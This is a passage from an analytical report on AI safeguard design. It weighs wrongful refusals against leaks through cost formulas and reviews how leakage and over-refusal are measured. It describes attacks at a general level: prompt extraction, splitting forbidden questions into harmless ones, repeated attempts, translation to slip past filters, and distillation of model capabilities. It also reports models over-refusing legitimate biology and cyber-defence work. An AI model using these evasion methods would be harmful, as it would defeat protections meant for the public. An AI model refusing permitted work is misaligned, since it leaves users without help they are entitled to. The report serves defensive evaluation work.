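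Caps still have advantages. They don't require a developer to put a number on every cost, which can be very hard. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the example of medical screening, where mistakes cause anxiety and pain. A developer can set a cap without knowing either L or the base rate, and can publicly promise one that outsiders can test. Caps also make classifiers easier to compare. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports that its classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests under a 5% cap, while a DeepSeek model with almost the same overall accuracy score caught 46.6%. A developer can also set a separate cap for borderline requests, as Sharma and colleagues did with OR-Bench, so that an average over all traffic doesn't hide how often they are refused.

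The main objection to a cap is that refusals below the limit don't count against a safeguard. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested an added instruction that primed a model to refuse. The instruction blocked no attacks, but it raised the refusal rate on 100 harmless prompts from 8% to 39%. A developer who counted every refusal against a safeguard would remove this instruction, but one who only had to stay below a 40% cap would have no reason to.

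Caps are also hard to meet exactly. According to *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, a classifier fitted to a limited sample cannot both approach the best possible classifier and guarantee that it stays within the cap. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), for example, thresholds tuned to a refusal budget exceeded it on held-out test prompts. The study had only 250 harmless prompts, so each refusal changed the measured rate by 0.4 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits but found the results too confusing, because a classifier's result jumps when its false positive rate crosses the limit.

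A developer can get most of the benefit of both methods by capping refusals to protect users, then working out how many refusals the cap allows for each leak prevented. If the developer would refuse 35,000 people to protect one hidden prompt, the cap is almost certainly too loose.

### A single trade-off parameter

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, propose a model called D-SEC, which they tested with a password-guessing game. In D-SEC, the developer chooses the defence that maximises

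(1 − λ) × Q + λ × R

Q measures security, for instance as the share of attackers who fail, and R measures usefulness, for instance as the share of legitimate sessions that finish without a block. The parameter λ (lambda) runs from 0, where only security counts, to 1, where only usefulness counts. The model counts whole sessions, so a session in which an attacker fails nine times and then succeeds counts as a successful attack. This reflects the harm better than counting each request separately.

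A λ of 0.5 gives Q and R equal weight, but they are shares of groups of very different sizes. At that setting, the developer gives up one percentage point of completed sessions for one point of failed attackers. If one session in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, one leak then counts as much as about 100,000 blocked sessions. For a leak to count as much as 6,600 blocked sessions, λ has to be about 0.94, and for 100, about 0.999. Most of the trade-offs a developer might reasonably consider therefore fall in the top few hundredths of the scale.

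Converting Q and R into comparable units is the hard part of the pricing problem, and Pfister and colleagues assume that someone has already done it. They also treat all successful attacks as equally severe, though they suggest developers could weight them by severity and likelihood.

In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, a small study of automatic tuning, Abdulkadir (2025) picked the weights by hand: 0.4 for each of two kinds of successful attack, 0.1 for harmless prompts whose answers a classifier flagged, and 0.1 for delay. At one attack in 100,000 requests, these weights would make one successful attack count as much as about 800,000 flagged answers if both kinds of attack fell together. Abdulkadir did not tune the weights for a real product, and advises developers of real ones to keep the goals separate or use explicit limits.

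### Estimating the two costs

The cost of a refusal includes the user's lost time, abandoned tasks and customers who leave. A developer could estimate much of this from its own records by checking how often refused users rephrase and succeed, how often they give up, and whether they cancel more often than similar users who were not refused. Ulvila and Gaffney recommend costing each step of the response to a false alarm, including the less obvious cost of slower service during an investigation. They note that companies rarely share such figures, and that industry surveys can suggest a range but cannot replace an organisation's own data.

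A single average for c, the cost of a refusal, can mislead. Rephrasing a homework question might take a minute, while a security team that loses its tools during a break-in could suffer far more harm. If borderline requests tend to be professional work, refusals do the most harm in the group where they are also most frequent.

For dangerous knowledge, L is the product of three uncertain quantities: the probability that the person who obtained the material tries to cause harm, how much the material raises their chance of success, and the damage if they succeed. The second excludes anything they could have learned elsewhere, so a leak that only repeats a textbook adds little to L, even if it looks alarming.

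L also depends on what the attacker already has. Sharma and colleagues modelled a weapons project as a series of steps that must all succeed. They gave the attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the best result in their tests. If partial answers were useless, an attacker who needed ten detailed answers would have only a 0.6% chance of getting them all. A leaked answer might then be worth almost nothing unless it was the last one the attacker needed. Sharma and colleagues describe the model as illustrative, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, but it shows that a constant L for each request is only an approximation.

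Different people also bear c and L. Users bear most of c, and the developer is affected only when they complain or leave. In a distillation attack, much of L falls on the developer, which may therefore refuse too many users to protect its own business. With dangerous knowledge, most of L falls on the public, and the developer bears only the part that reaches it through lawsuits, regulation or a damaged reputation. In that case the developer may undervalue both c and L, so its threshold could be too strict or too lax.

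### When a leak could be catastrophic

Suppose that a refusal costs $5 on average and that the worst result of a leak is an attack that does $10 billion of damage. Setting B becomes cheaper than setting A when a leak costs more than $33,000 on average, which means that more than about three leaks in a million lead to such an attack. Refusing everything becomes the cheapest choice when a leak costs more than $10 million on average, or when more than one leak in a thousand leads to such an attack. All these figures are invented, but they show why the choice between A and B is difficult. It depends on whether the probability that a leak leads to such an attack is nearer one in a million or one in 100,000, and nobody has the data to tell which.

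If L is large enough, the formula results in refusing everything. This may be reasonable for a narrow subject, such as the production of a nerve agent, where a developer can forbid the whole category in its policy. Across all of biology, it would block a great many legitimate questions. Developers can limit this by estimating L separately for each subject, so that the worst imaginable leak doesn't set the threshold for every question about proteins.

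Cárdenas and colleagues call unknown costs and attack rates the biggest drawback of the expected-cost method, and note that both can change while a system is running. They propose choosing the system that does best in the worst case. The evaluator states how far attackers could change the base rate, how much they could lower the detection rate, and how much the false alarm rate might rise, then calculates the cost under the most damaging combination.

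This method does not always favour the stricter of settings A and B. If attackers adapt so that 40% of the attacks each setting would have caught get through, setting B catches only 0.3 more attacks a day than setting A, and the break-even point rises from 6,600 refusals to 11,000. If attackers instead send ten times as many attacks, the break-even point falls to about 660. Cárdenas and colleagues expect the highest plausible attack rate to be the worst case in most practical situations. However, their method assumes fixed costs, so it helps with uncertainty about attackers but not about L.

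Developers can also cap harm instead of refusals. *Safety Game* (2025) describes a method for choosing among a model's possible answers that keeps the total expected risk within a fixed budget. An answer with a 15% chance of being unsafe can still be sent if the other answers in the mixture are safe enough. With such a budget, a developer would not need to assign a numerical value to a catastrophe, but would still need to estimate how likely each answer is to contribute to one. Errors in those estimates could let the risk exceed the budget without anyone noticing.

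### When refused users go elsewhere

A wrongful refusal can weaken security as well as waste time and lose business, because the refused user may move to a less protected tool. The formula so far leaves this out. An engineer might paste confidential code into a service the company has never vetted, or a researcher might switch to a model with no safeguards and a weaker record on privacy. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes a security design for AI agents, warns that blocking legitimate actions gives users a reason to disable the safety layer, as happened with overly aggressive antivirus software. A user who disables a safeguard after one false alarm also loses its protection against later attacks.

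Attackers who are blocked can also turn to another model. If they obtain the same material there, the safeguard has prevented less harm than its detection rate suggests.

Let w be the share of wrongly refused users who move to a less protected tool, s the average security cost when one does, and a the share of stopped attackers who get the same thing elsewhere. The extended cost per request is

cost = (1 − p) × F × (c + w × s) + p × (1 − D) × L + p × D × a × L

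and the cheapest point on the ROC curve is now where

slope = (1 − p)(c + ws) / pL(1 − a)

Both additions make the required slope steeper, so they favour a higher threshold and fewer refusals. They fit easily into Cárdenas and colleagues' general formula, which already allows a cost for detected attacks. Suppose one refused user in ten moves to a less protected tool, at an average security cost of $20 per move. A refusal then costs $7 instead of $5, and setting B is worthwhile only if a leak costs more than $46,200. If 30% of stopped attackers also succeed elsewhere, this break-even cost rises to $66,000, twice the original.

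The share w probably isn't constant. People may tolerate an occasional refusal but leave after several, in which case w rises with F. Each additional point of false positives then does more harm than the average point, because it also makes users the system already refuses more likely to leave. The marginal cost of a refusal becomes c + s(w + F × w′), where w′ is the rate at which w rises with F. A developer that measured w at a low refusal rate and then tightened its safeguard would underestimate the security it was losing.

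## Measuring leakage when attackers can try again

The cost formula in the previous section treats every missed attack as one leak of a fixed size. Real leaks range from a vague hint to a complete answer, and an attacker who gets only a hint can ask again. Developers therefore need to measure how much each answer gives away and how much an attacker can gather over many requests.

### Dangerous answers

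Evaluators usually grade dangerous answers against a rubric that describes what a useful answer would contain. *ADVERSA* (2026) uses a five-point scale because a yes-or-no label cannot distinguish a complete refusal from an answer that explains the general idea but leaves out the details needed to act on it. Three AI models grade each answer, and the attack counts as successful if at least two of them score the answer 4 or higher.

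Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it meets at least half as many rubric criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards. This comparison is useful because the tricks that get past a safeguard can also make a model worse at its task. One method of disguising requests and answers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

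Anthropic's rubrics for chemical weapons questions count technical keywords, such as temperatures and reagents, that good answers tend to contain. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) planted serious but inconspicuous mistakes in detailed answers, and the rubric caught only 10.5% of them. Chemical weapons experts also compared 120 pairs of answers. The rubric agreed with the experts 75% of the time, barely more than the 72% achieved by always choosing the longer answer. A more elaborate method, in which a model compares each part of an answer with reference answers, agreed with the experts 88% of the time and caught about half of the planted mistakes.

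A keyword rubric can count a useless answer as a leak, which makes a safeguard look worse than it is. It can also miss a good answer that uses different words. Published, expert-checked procedures for making harmless chemicals contained about 40% of the keywords in their rubrics, while answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained 82%.

The choice of grader also changes the result. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated graders with human labels. One test used 330 answers from attacks that the model had not refused outright, and people had judged 73 of these attacks successful. A widely used grader agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time. Judging from its other scores, it counted about 85 attacks as successful, including about 30 that had failed, and missed about 18 that had succeeded. The best grader counted 3.9% of the failed attacks as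 successes.

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a grader gave 0.875 out of 1 to an answer that plainly declined to write a sexist email, because it missed the refusal and rated the text as convincing and specific. Based on the grader's scores, between 66% and 99% of helpful answers to harmless prompts were also labeled successful attacks. Leakage rates are hard to compare unless the same grader produced them.

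### Hidden prompts and training data

When attackers try to extract a hidden prompt, evaluators can compare the answer with the original text. Das and colleagues check whether the answer equals the prompt exactly, whether it contains the whole prompt, and how similar the two texts are in wording and meaning. They measure wording with ROUGE-L, which uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. One version divides the length of this series by the length of the prompt, so an answer that contains 60 words of a 100-word prompt in the right order scores 0.6. For meaning, they convert both texts to lists of numbers and count an attack as successful if the similarity is at least 0.9.

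A paraphrase can reveal everything in a prompt and still score low on word overlap. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, scored the same outputs from an undefended GPT-5-mini by wording and by meaning. In one set of attacks, no output reached 0.9 on ROUGE-L, which measures wording, but a model that judged meaning classified 54% as leaks. The two measures gave similar results for GPT-4.1-mini under another set of attacks, at 61% and 59%, so the gap depends on the model and the attack.

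The same problem can make a defence look better than it is. Jawad and Brunel tested a filter that blocks any answer repeating five consecutive words of the prompt. It cut GPT-4.1-mini's leakage, judged by meaning, from 59% to 3%. When the attacks asked for the answer in another language, the filter cut leakage only from 59% to 48%.

These figures are averages over a list of attacks, but a real attacker can try the whole list and keep the best answer. Jawad and Brunel's own defence is an instruction added to the end of the prompt. They tune it mainly on the worst leak from 50 attacks, which allows for repeated attempts, but they report their final results as averages. On one list of 59 attacks, the defence left an average success rate of 8% on GPT-5-mini. An attacker who tried all 59 would still get only about 8% of the prompts if a few prompts leaked to every attack and the rest never leaked,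 but could get most of them if each attack worked on different prompts.

Evaluators usually measure leakage of training data by giving the model the opening of a passage from that data and checking whether it continues the passage verbatim, often for 50 tokens (words or parts of words). This test is easy to score but misses near copies. A single try can also understate the risk, because a model's output is usually partly random. A passage with a 1% chance of appearing in one answer has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent answers.

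### Copied capabilities

To measure how much of a model's capabilities an attacker could copy, evaluators train a second model, called the surrogate, on the first model's answers and test what it can do, because no single answer shows how much has leaked. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark of this kind, covering six extraction attacks and ten defences. In the main comparison, each attack sent 1,000 queries to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and used the answers to train one with 8 billion.

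Liu and colleagues measured the surrogates' accuracy on six standard tests and their fidelity, meaning how closely their answers to new prompts resembled the original model's. The three most accurate surrogates all scored about 61%, but one of them had the lowest fidelity of all six surrogates, at 0.07 compared with 0.35 for the highest. It had been trained on extracted answers without the surrounding text, so it could solve problems without sounding like the original model.

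Liu and colleagues do not report how well the surrogate did before training, so it is unclear how much of this accuracy came from the attacks. They also tested four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries. The increase in queries raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points for one attack and lowered it for the other three, so the surrogate probably had most of its ability before training. Even 10,000 queries is far fewer than the millions of exchanges in the campaigns that Anthropic has reported.

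The defences have four different goals, and Liu and colleagues judged each defence by its own goal. These tests used Qwen models and up to three of the attacks.

| Defence | Number tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect suspicious queries | 3 | Two caught every batch from one attack but almost none from another |
| Alter answers so that they are less useful for training | 3 | Surrogate accuracy changed by between −3.5 and +0.6 percentage points |
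| Put a hidden mark in answers that a surrogate should inherit | 3 | The mark rarely showed up reliably in the surrogate |
| Test whether a finished model is a copy | 1 | Worse than random guessing |

The query detectors examined queries in batches of 50. Two detectors caught every batch from an attack that generates its own follow-up questions, but at most 5% of batches from an attack that draws on a fixed pool of ordinary-looking questions. Their reported false positive rate was zero, but it was measured on only four benign batches. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all benign batches would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

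One of the marking methods could lead to false accusations. Its test found extremely strong evidence of a mark (a p-value of about 3 in 100 million) in a surrogate trained on unmarked answers. The test for copied models gave its highest score to a model that Liu and colleagues had included as an unrelated control. That control is from the same family as the original model, which may partly explain the failure.

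Attackers can also rewrite answers before training to remove a mark, but translating answers into another language and back lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 5 to 11 points. Defenses that alter answers might also harm legitimate customers, who would receive the same altered answers, but the benchmark does not measure this.

### How harmless answers add up

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much attackers learn when they split a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones. They compare the attacker's beliefs before and after the conversation. If the attacker gives the correct answer a probability of p₀ beforehand and p₁ afterwards, then

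leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

An attacker who goes from 10% to 90% confidence in the correct answer gains about 1.98 units, using natural logarithms. One who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% also becomes nine times as confident but gains only about 0.02 units. The second gain is smaller because the formula multiplies by p₁, the attacker's final confidence, and this attacker still does not know the answer.

Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. They chose questions that a safety filter flagged as unsafe, put that filter on the model's inputs and outputs, and had a smaller model attack it. With the better of two attacking models, splitting the biology questions gained an average of 0.95 units, against 0.43 for a conventional attack that tried to get the forbidden answer directly. The filter flagged the split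 questions 0.34 times per attack and the conventional ones 1.15 times. In chemistry, with the same attacking model, splitting gained 0.48 units and the conventional attack 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance.

To guarantee safety against such attackers, a safeguard would have to limit the total they can learn. Glukhov and colleagues define this limit using expected leakage, which averages over the answers the model might give. It counts only increased confidence in forbidden answers, so an attacker who becomes certain of a harmless falsehood has gained nothing. A safeguard satisfies a limit of ε (epsilon) per question if expected leakage never exceeds ε for any question the attacker asks and any starting beliefs in a specified set.

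Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks at most ε, the answers to k separate questions leak at most kε, plus a term for how the answers depend on each other. This term is zero in the simplest cases, such as when the answers are independent given what the attacker already believes. In such a case, the developer has to limit each answer to 0.05 units to guarantee that 20 questions leak at most 1 unit in total.

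One way to meet the limit is to withhold answers at random. The system returns the real answer with probability

t = ε / (the most that any one question could leak)

and otherwise returns nothing. If the worst question could leak 0.5 units and the limit is 0.05, the system answers one time in ten. Legitimate users get the same treatment, so the expected usefulness of the answers also falls to a tenth.

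Glukhov and colleagues prove that any safeguard with this guarantee also limits legitimate users, though cleverer safeguards could do better. A user can learn at most ε plus two other terms from an answer. The first is how much of what the user wants to know goes beyond what the attacker wants to know. The second is how much the answer would increase the attacker's confidence in permitted conclusions. The bound uses the forbidden question and attacker that make these terms smallest. Someone with an unrelated question can still learn a lot, but an immunologist whose question is nearly the same as an attacker's can learn little more than the attacker is allowed to.

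The theorem does not give the size of the loss for a real system. To calculate this, a developer would need to know what attackers already believe and which question would leak the most, neither of which is practical to work out for a large model. Attackers also have some control over the number of questions, because they can open more accounts. As k grows, the amount each answer may leak approaches zero, so the guarantee is only useful if the developer can limit how many questions one attacker asks.

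### Repeated attempts and long sessions

Repeated attempts also help attackers who want a single forbidden answer. If a safeguard detects 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Raising the detection rate to 99% cuts this to 18%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts still has a 63% chance of success.

False positives also accumulate. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and a safeguard may check each one. If flags are independent, a legitimate session of n steps has a 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ chance of being flagged at least once, where F is the false positive rate per step. A 200-step session has a 9.5% chance of being interrupted if the rate is 0.05%, and a 53% chance if it is 0.38%.

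Anthropic published these two rates for its newer and older classifiers, but it did not measure them per agent step. Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38% increase in refusals on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, so it amounts to 19 conversations. An agent's steps may be more or less likely than a chat to trigger a classifier, so the session figures show how errors accumulate but do not predict how often Claude's users are interrupted.

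Real errors are rarely independent, and this can change both results a lot. Suppose a safeguard misses half of the attacks from one family in ten and catches everything else, which gives the same 95% detection rate. Over 20 attempts, an attacker who picks one family at random and sticks with it has only about a 10% chance of success, while one who picks a family at random each time still has a 64% chance, and one who finds the weak family can do even better.

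For legitimate users, flags probably cluster in sessions about sensitive subjects, such as biology or security. The table compares independent flags with a case where all the flags fall in 5% of sessions.

| False positive rate per step | Interrupted sessions if flags are independent | Interrupted sessions if 5% of sessions get every flag | Interruptions within that 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 87% |
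| 0.38% | 53% | 5% | Nearly 100% |

When flags cluster, a smaller share of sessions is interrupted, but the number of flags stays the same. Most users never see a flag, while people in the affected fields can hardly finish a long task.

Cunningham and colleagues report both results per query and how long attackers took, which helps measure leakage when attackers can try repeatedly. They count a high-risk vulnerability when one attack method gets harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions. Paid testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the older two-classifier design (about one per 53,000) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (about one per 113,000). Four methods got answers to all eight questions from the older system, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

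Two discoveries are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the older design, testers would still have had about a one-in-five chance of finding two or fewer. The results also depend on who is trying. On the later two-stage cascade, no paid tester found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in similar detail to an unprotected model, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

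### The Gandalf experiment

Pfister and colleagues at the security company Lakera measured leakage over whole sessions with real people. In their online game, Gandalf, a chatbot's hidden prompt contains a password, and players try to get the chatbot to reveal it. Players move up a level by entering the correct password, so the game records whether the secret leaked without a rubric or a grader. It also captures partial leaks that add up, because a player can work out the password from several hints.

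For five weeks in late 2024, Pfister and colleagues ran a randomised version of the game. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in 36,286 sessions, where a session is one player's attempts at one level. They randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks: general chat, summarising text, or talking only about wizards. The first level had no defence, and the second had a short instruction not to reveal the password. The next three levels came in random order, and each had a different defence: a filter for certain words, a second model that checked the conversation, or a long, detailed instruction. The last level combined all of these.

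The previous section introduced D-SEC's measures of security and usefulness, which Pfister and colleagues call the attacker failure rate and the session completion rate. They also calculate the average number of attempts successful attackers needed. The table gives results for GPT-4 as a general chatbot. The last two columns come from single prompts, so subtracting each value from 100% gives the completion rate for sessions with one request.

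| Defence | Attacker failure rate | Attempts per successful attacker | Ordinary requests refused | Borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 20% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Short instruction and word filter | 43% | 16.4 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Short instruction and checking model | 39% | 13.9 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long instruction | 93% | 33.9 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Everything combined | 78% | 86.6 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

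The combined defence shows how misleading a rate per request can be. Successful attackers needed 87 attempts on average, so almost all their attempts failed, but 22% of sessions ended with the password. The combined defence appears weaker than the long instruction alone only because players had to beat all the earlier levels to reach it. Pfister and colleagues report that between 2.9% and 6.4% of those who played the last level beat it, depending on the task. These percentages match the number who beat it divided by the number who had finished the middle levels, so the denominator may include people who never tried the last level.

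To compare the three middle defences on the same attacks, Pfister and colleagues resubmitted the last prompt of each session to all of them. They left out the summarising task and any prompt that the short instruction alone could stop. Only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by all three defences, and each defence caught some that the others missed. Blocking a request when any defence flagged it stopped 87% of attacks but allowed only 62% of borderline requests. Blocking only when all three flagged it allowed 99% of borderline requests but stopped 15% of attacks. Rules between these extremes often gave a better balance.

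Pfister and colleagues also tested a rule that ends a session after a set number of flags. They took successful sessions in which no defence had caught the final prompt, and ran every prompt through the defences again. Ending the session after three flags from the combined defence would have stopped 75% of these attackers. The rule works because most attackers are flagged several times before they find a prompt that gets through.

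They had no real legitimate sessions to test this rule on, so they estimated the completion rate by assuming that false flags are independent. Suppose a legitimate user sends ten requests, and the combined defence flags each at the rate in the table. A session of ordinary requests would almost never reach three flags, but about half of the sessions of borderline requests would. A session with one or two refused requests still counts as complete under this rule, so the completion rate doesn't reflect all the refusals that legitimate users face.

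The three-flag rule would affect more legitimate users if false flags clustered in certain sessions. With 200 steps per session and a false positive rate of 0.05% per step, about 0.015% of sessions would reach three flags if the flags were independent. If the same number of flags all fell in 5% of sessions, about 1.6% of all sessions would reach three, roughly 100 times as many. A developer should test such a rule on whole sessions from real users before relying on it.

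Defences can also make answers worse without causing refusals. The long instruction made GPT-4 refuse only 0.2% of ordinary requests, but its median answer was about 15% shorter than without a defence, and the content changed too. Shorter answers are not always worse, and Pfister and colleagues did not ask people to rate them, but a count of refusals would miss these changes completely.

The experiment has other limits. A password is a short secret with one correct form, so the results may not apply to dangerous knowledge, where an attacker can benefit from a partly correct answer. The legitimate prompts came from a public collection and a handmade set of 60 borderline requests, not from users of a real product. Pfister and colleagues put more work into the long instruction than into the checking model, and they warn against using the results to rank types of defence. All three OpenAI models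 are now old, so the failure rates for particular defences are out of date, but developers can still use the method of scoring whole sessions separately for attackers and legitimate users.

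## Measuring how often legitimate requests are refused

A refusal rate divides the number of refusals by the number of requests, conversations, sessions or users, and the choice of denominator can change the result a hundredfold. Suppose 100 people each hold ten conversations of ten requests, and a safeguard wrongly refuses five of the 10,000 requests. The rate is then 0.05 wrongful refusals per 100 requests, 0.5 per 100 conversations and 5 per 100 users.

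| Refusals divided by | All five in one conversation | One each for five people |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Conversations | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Users | 1% | 5% |

The rate also depends on which requests the developer samples. Everyday traffic shows how often an average user is refused, but it contains few requests that are hard for safeguards to handle correctly. Developers can sample their own traffic or use WildChat, a set of roughly one million conversations from people who shared their ChatGPT logs in exchange for free access. Some WildChat requests are not legitimate, so some of the refusals a developer counts may be correct.

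### The 0.38% and 0.05% figures

Sharma and colleagues measured a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals from Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, or 19 of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. With so few refusals, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24% to 0.59%. The sample is large enough to show that the classifiers blocked fewer than one extra conversation in a hundred, but if 1% of the conversations were about chemistry, it contained only 50 of them, too few to show much about chemists.

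The figure counts only the refusals added by the classifiers, so it leaves out legitimate requests that the model refused on its own. These classifiers also guarded only against chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to rules covering biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times as high.

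The 0.05% figure comes from Cunningham and colleagues' month-long trial of the newer system. This was a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score real traffic but don't act on it. A month of traffic to a popular model is probably enough to make sampling error negligible. However, the figure is a share of queries, so if conversations average five queries, up to 0.25% of conversations could be flagged. It also includes any real attacks that the classifiers caught, which makes it slightly too high as a measure of wrongful refusals. Nobody in a shadow deployment receives a refusal and then rephrases and tries again, so a live system might collect more flags from the same people.

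The 0.38% and 0.05% rates are hard to compare because they use different units and cover different subjects and models. The older sample was also too small to measure a rate of 0.05%, which would produce only two or three refusals in 5,000 conversations.

Both figures are averages, which can hide a high refusal rate for a small group. If one request in a thousand came from a particular profession, refusing half of those requests and no others would also give a rate of 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues checked for this by running their classifiers on several samples of chemistry.

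| Sample | Share the classifiers blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | 0.38%, in addition to the model's own refusals |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4%, in addition to the model's own refusals |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26.05% |

The classifiers blocked the WildChat chemistry requests about nine times as often as average Claude.ai conversations. The model itself refused another 3.6%, so 7% of these requests failed in total. Sharma and colleagues think the rate on GPQA is high because the classifiers have limited ability to interpret difficult chemistry. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, which supports this explanation.

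The safeguard also affected people who were not chemists. The input classifier's instructions were to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content, because attackers use codes to hide what they are asking. Someone inventing a language for a novel could therefore trigger a safeguard against chemical weapons. If chemistry made up 1% of Claude.ai traffic and had the same 3.4% rate, it would account for less than a tenth of the 0.38-point increase, and most of the blocked conversations would have been about something else.

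### Test sets of borderline requests

Borderline requests are rare in everyday traffic, so researchers write or generate their own. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 safe prompts, many of them built around an alarming word with an innocent meaning, such as "kill" in a question about a computer process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues published in 2024, is much larger because most of the process was automated. One language model rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones that still looked harmful, and other models voted on whether the results were safe. FORTRESS, a 2025 benchmark from the company Scale AI, pairs attacks written by experts with harmless versions of the same requests, so researchers can measure both wrongly answered and wrongly refused requests on similar material.

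*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent six models 5,914 harmless prompts from public benchmarks and found that the models refused almost none of the prompts from the classic over-refusal sets. When refusals are this rare, a set can't reveal small differences between models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 214 safe prompts from XSTest. A model that refused none of them could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 1.4% on prompts of that kind.

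Scores also depend on how researchers combine the results. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses OR-Bench's three labels (direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal) and counts both kinds of refusal. It then averages the refusal rate on XSTest with the rate on 962 OR-Bench prompts. Because XSTest is much smaller, one refused XSTest prompt raises the average as much as four or five refused OR-Bench prompts.

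A model that has learned that killing a computer process is harmless may still refuse a virologist's legitimate request, so newer test sets cover professional work. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research and argues that the refusal rate alone ranks models wrongly. A model that refuses 30% of such prompts might be refusing the most dangerous 30% or a random 30%. *RefusalBench* therefore adds 15 prompts that a model should refuse and sends each one to every model five times.

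A developer has to know how common borderline requests are to convert the refusal rate on them into a refusal rate on real traffic. Refusing 10% of borderline requests adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate if they make up 1% of traffic, and 1 point if they make up 10%.

### Refused cyber defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 prompts collected from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, rather than prompts written for the study. In the competition, student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. The paper counts every refusal as an error because the competition had authorised the work. The models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

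Refusal rates varied widely by type of task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis.

Campbell and colleagues also looked for wording that triggered refusals. Prompts that contained any of 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", had a refusal rate of 30.5%, compared with 11.2% for the others. Telling the model that the work was authorised also seemed to increase refusals, with a rate of 21.8% for prompts that did so and 11.6% for those that didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may treat such statements as a warning sign because attackers often make them falsely.

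The list of words explains only a small part of the problem, since the published rates imply that about seven in eight refused prompts contained none of them. A classifier that used the meaning of the whole prompt predicted refusals much better (area under the ROC curve 0.83) than one that used only the words and statements of authorisation (0.57). The study's highest refusal rate was 50%, for prompts with both an attack word and a statement of authorisation, but it appears to be based on only about ten prompts.

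The evidence that authorisation statements increase refusals is also weaker than it looks. Campbell and colleagues rewrote refused prompts to remove these statements, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But a model that refuses a prompt once may answer the same prompt on a second try. A fairer test would also have sent the original prompts again.

The refusal counts are also uncertain because a program made them by searching each response for typical phrases, including "potentially malicious". A complete, helpful answer that described a file this way would count as a refusal, which could inflate the rate for malware analysis in particular. Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The program had marked 50% of them as refusals, but a majority of the three judged only 35% to be refusals.

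Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't follow. The program marked only 12.2% of all responses as refusals, so the sample they checked must have contained an unusually large share of marked responses. If it contained 100 marked and 100 unmarked responses, the reported agreement implies that 35 of the marked ones were not refusals and 5 of the unmarked ones were. Unmarked responses far outnumber marked ones in the full set, so the two kinds of error roughly cancel out and the overall rate stays near 12%.

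These models are too old for the rates to describe current products, but newer models can have the same problem. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in security-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused legitimate requests more often.

### Claude Fable 5 on independent benchmarks

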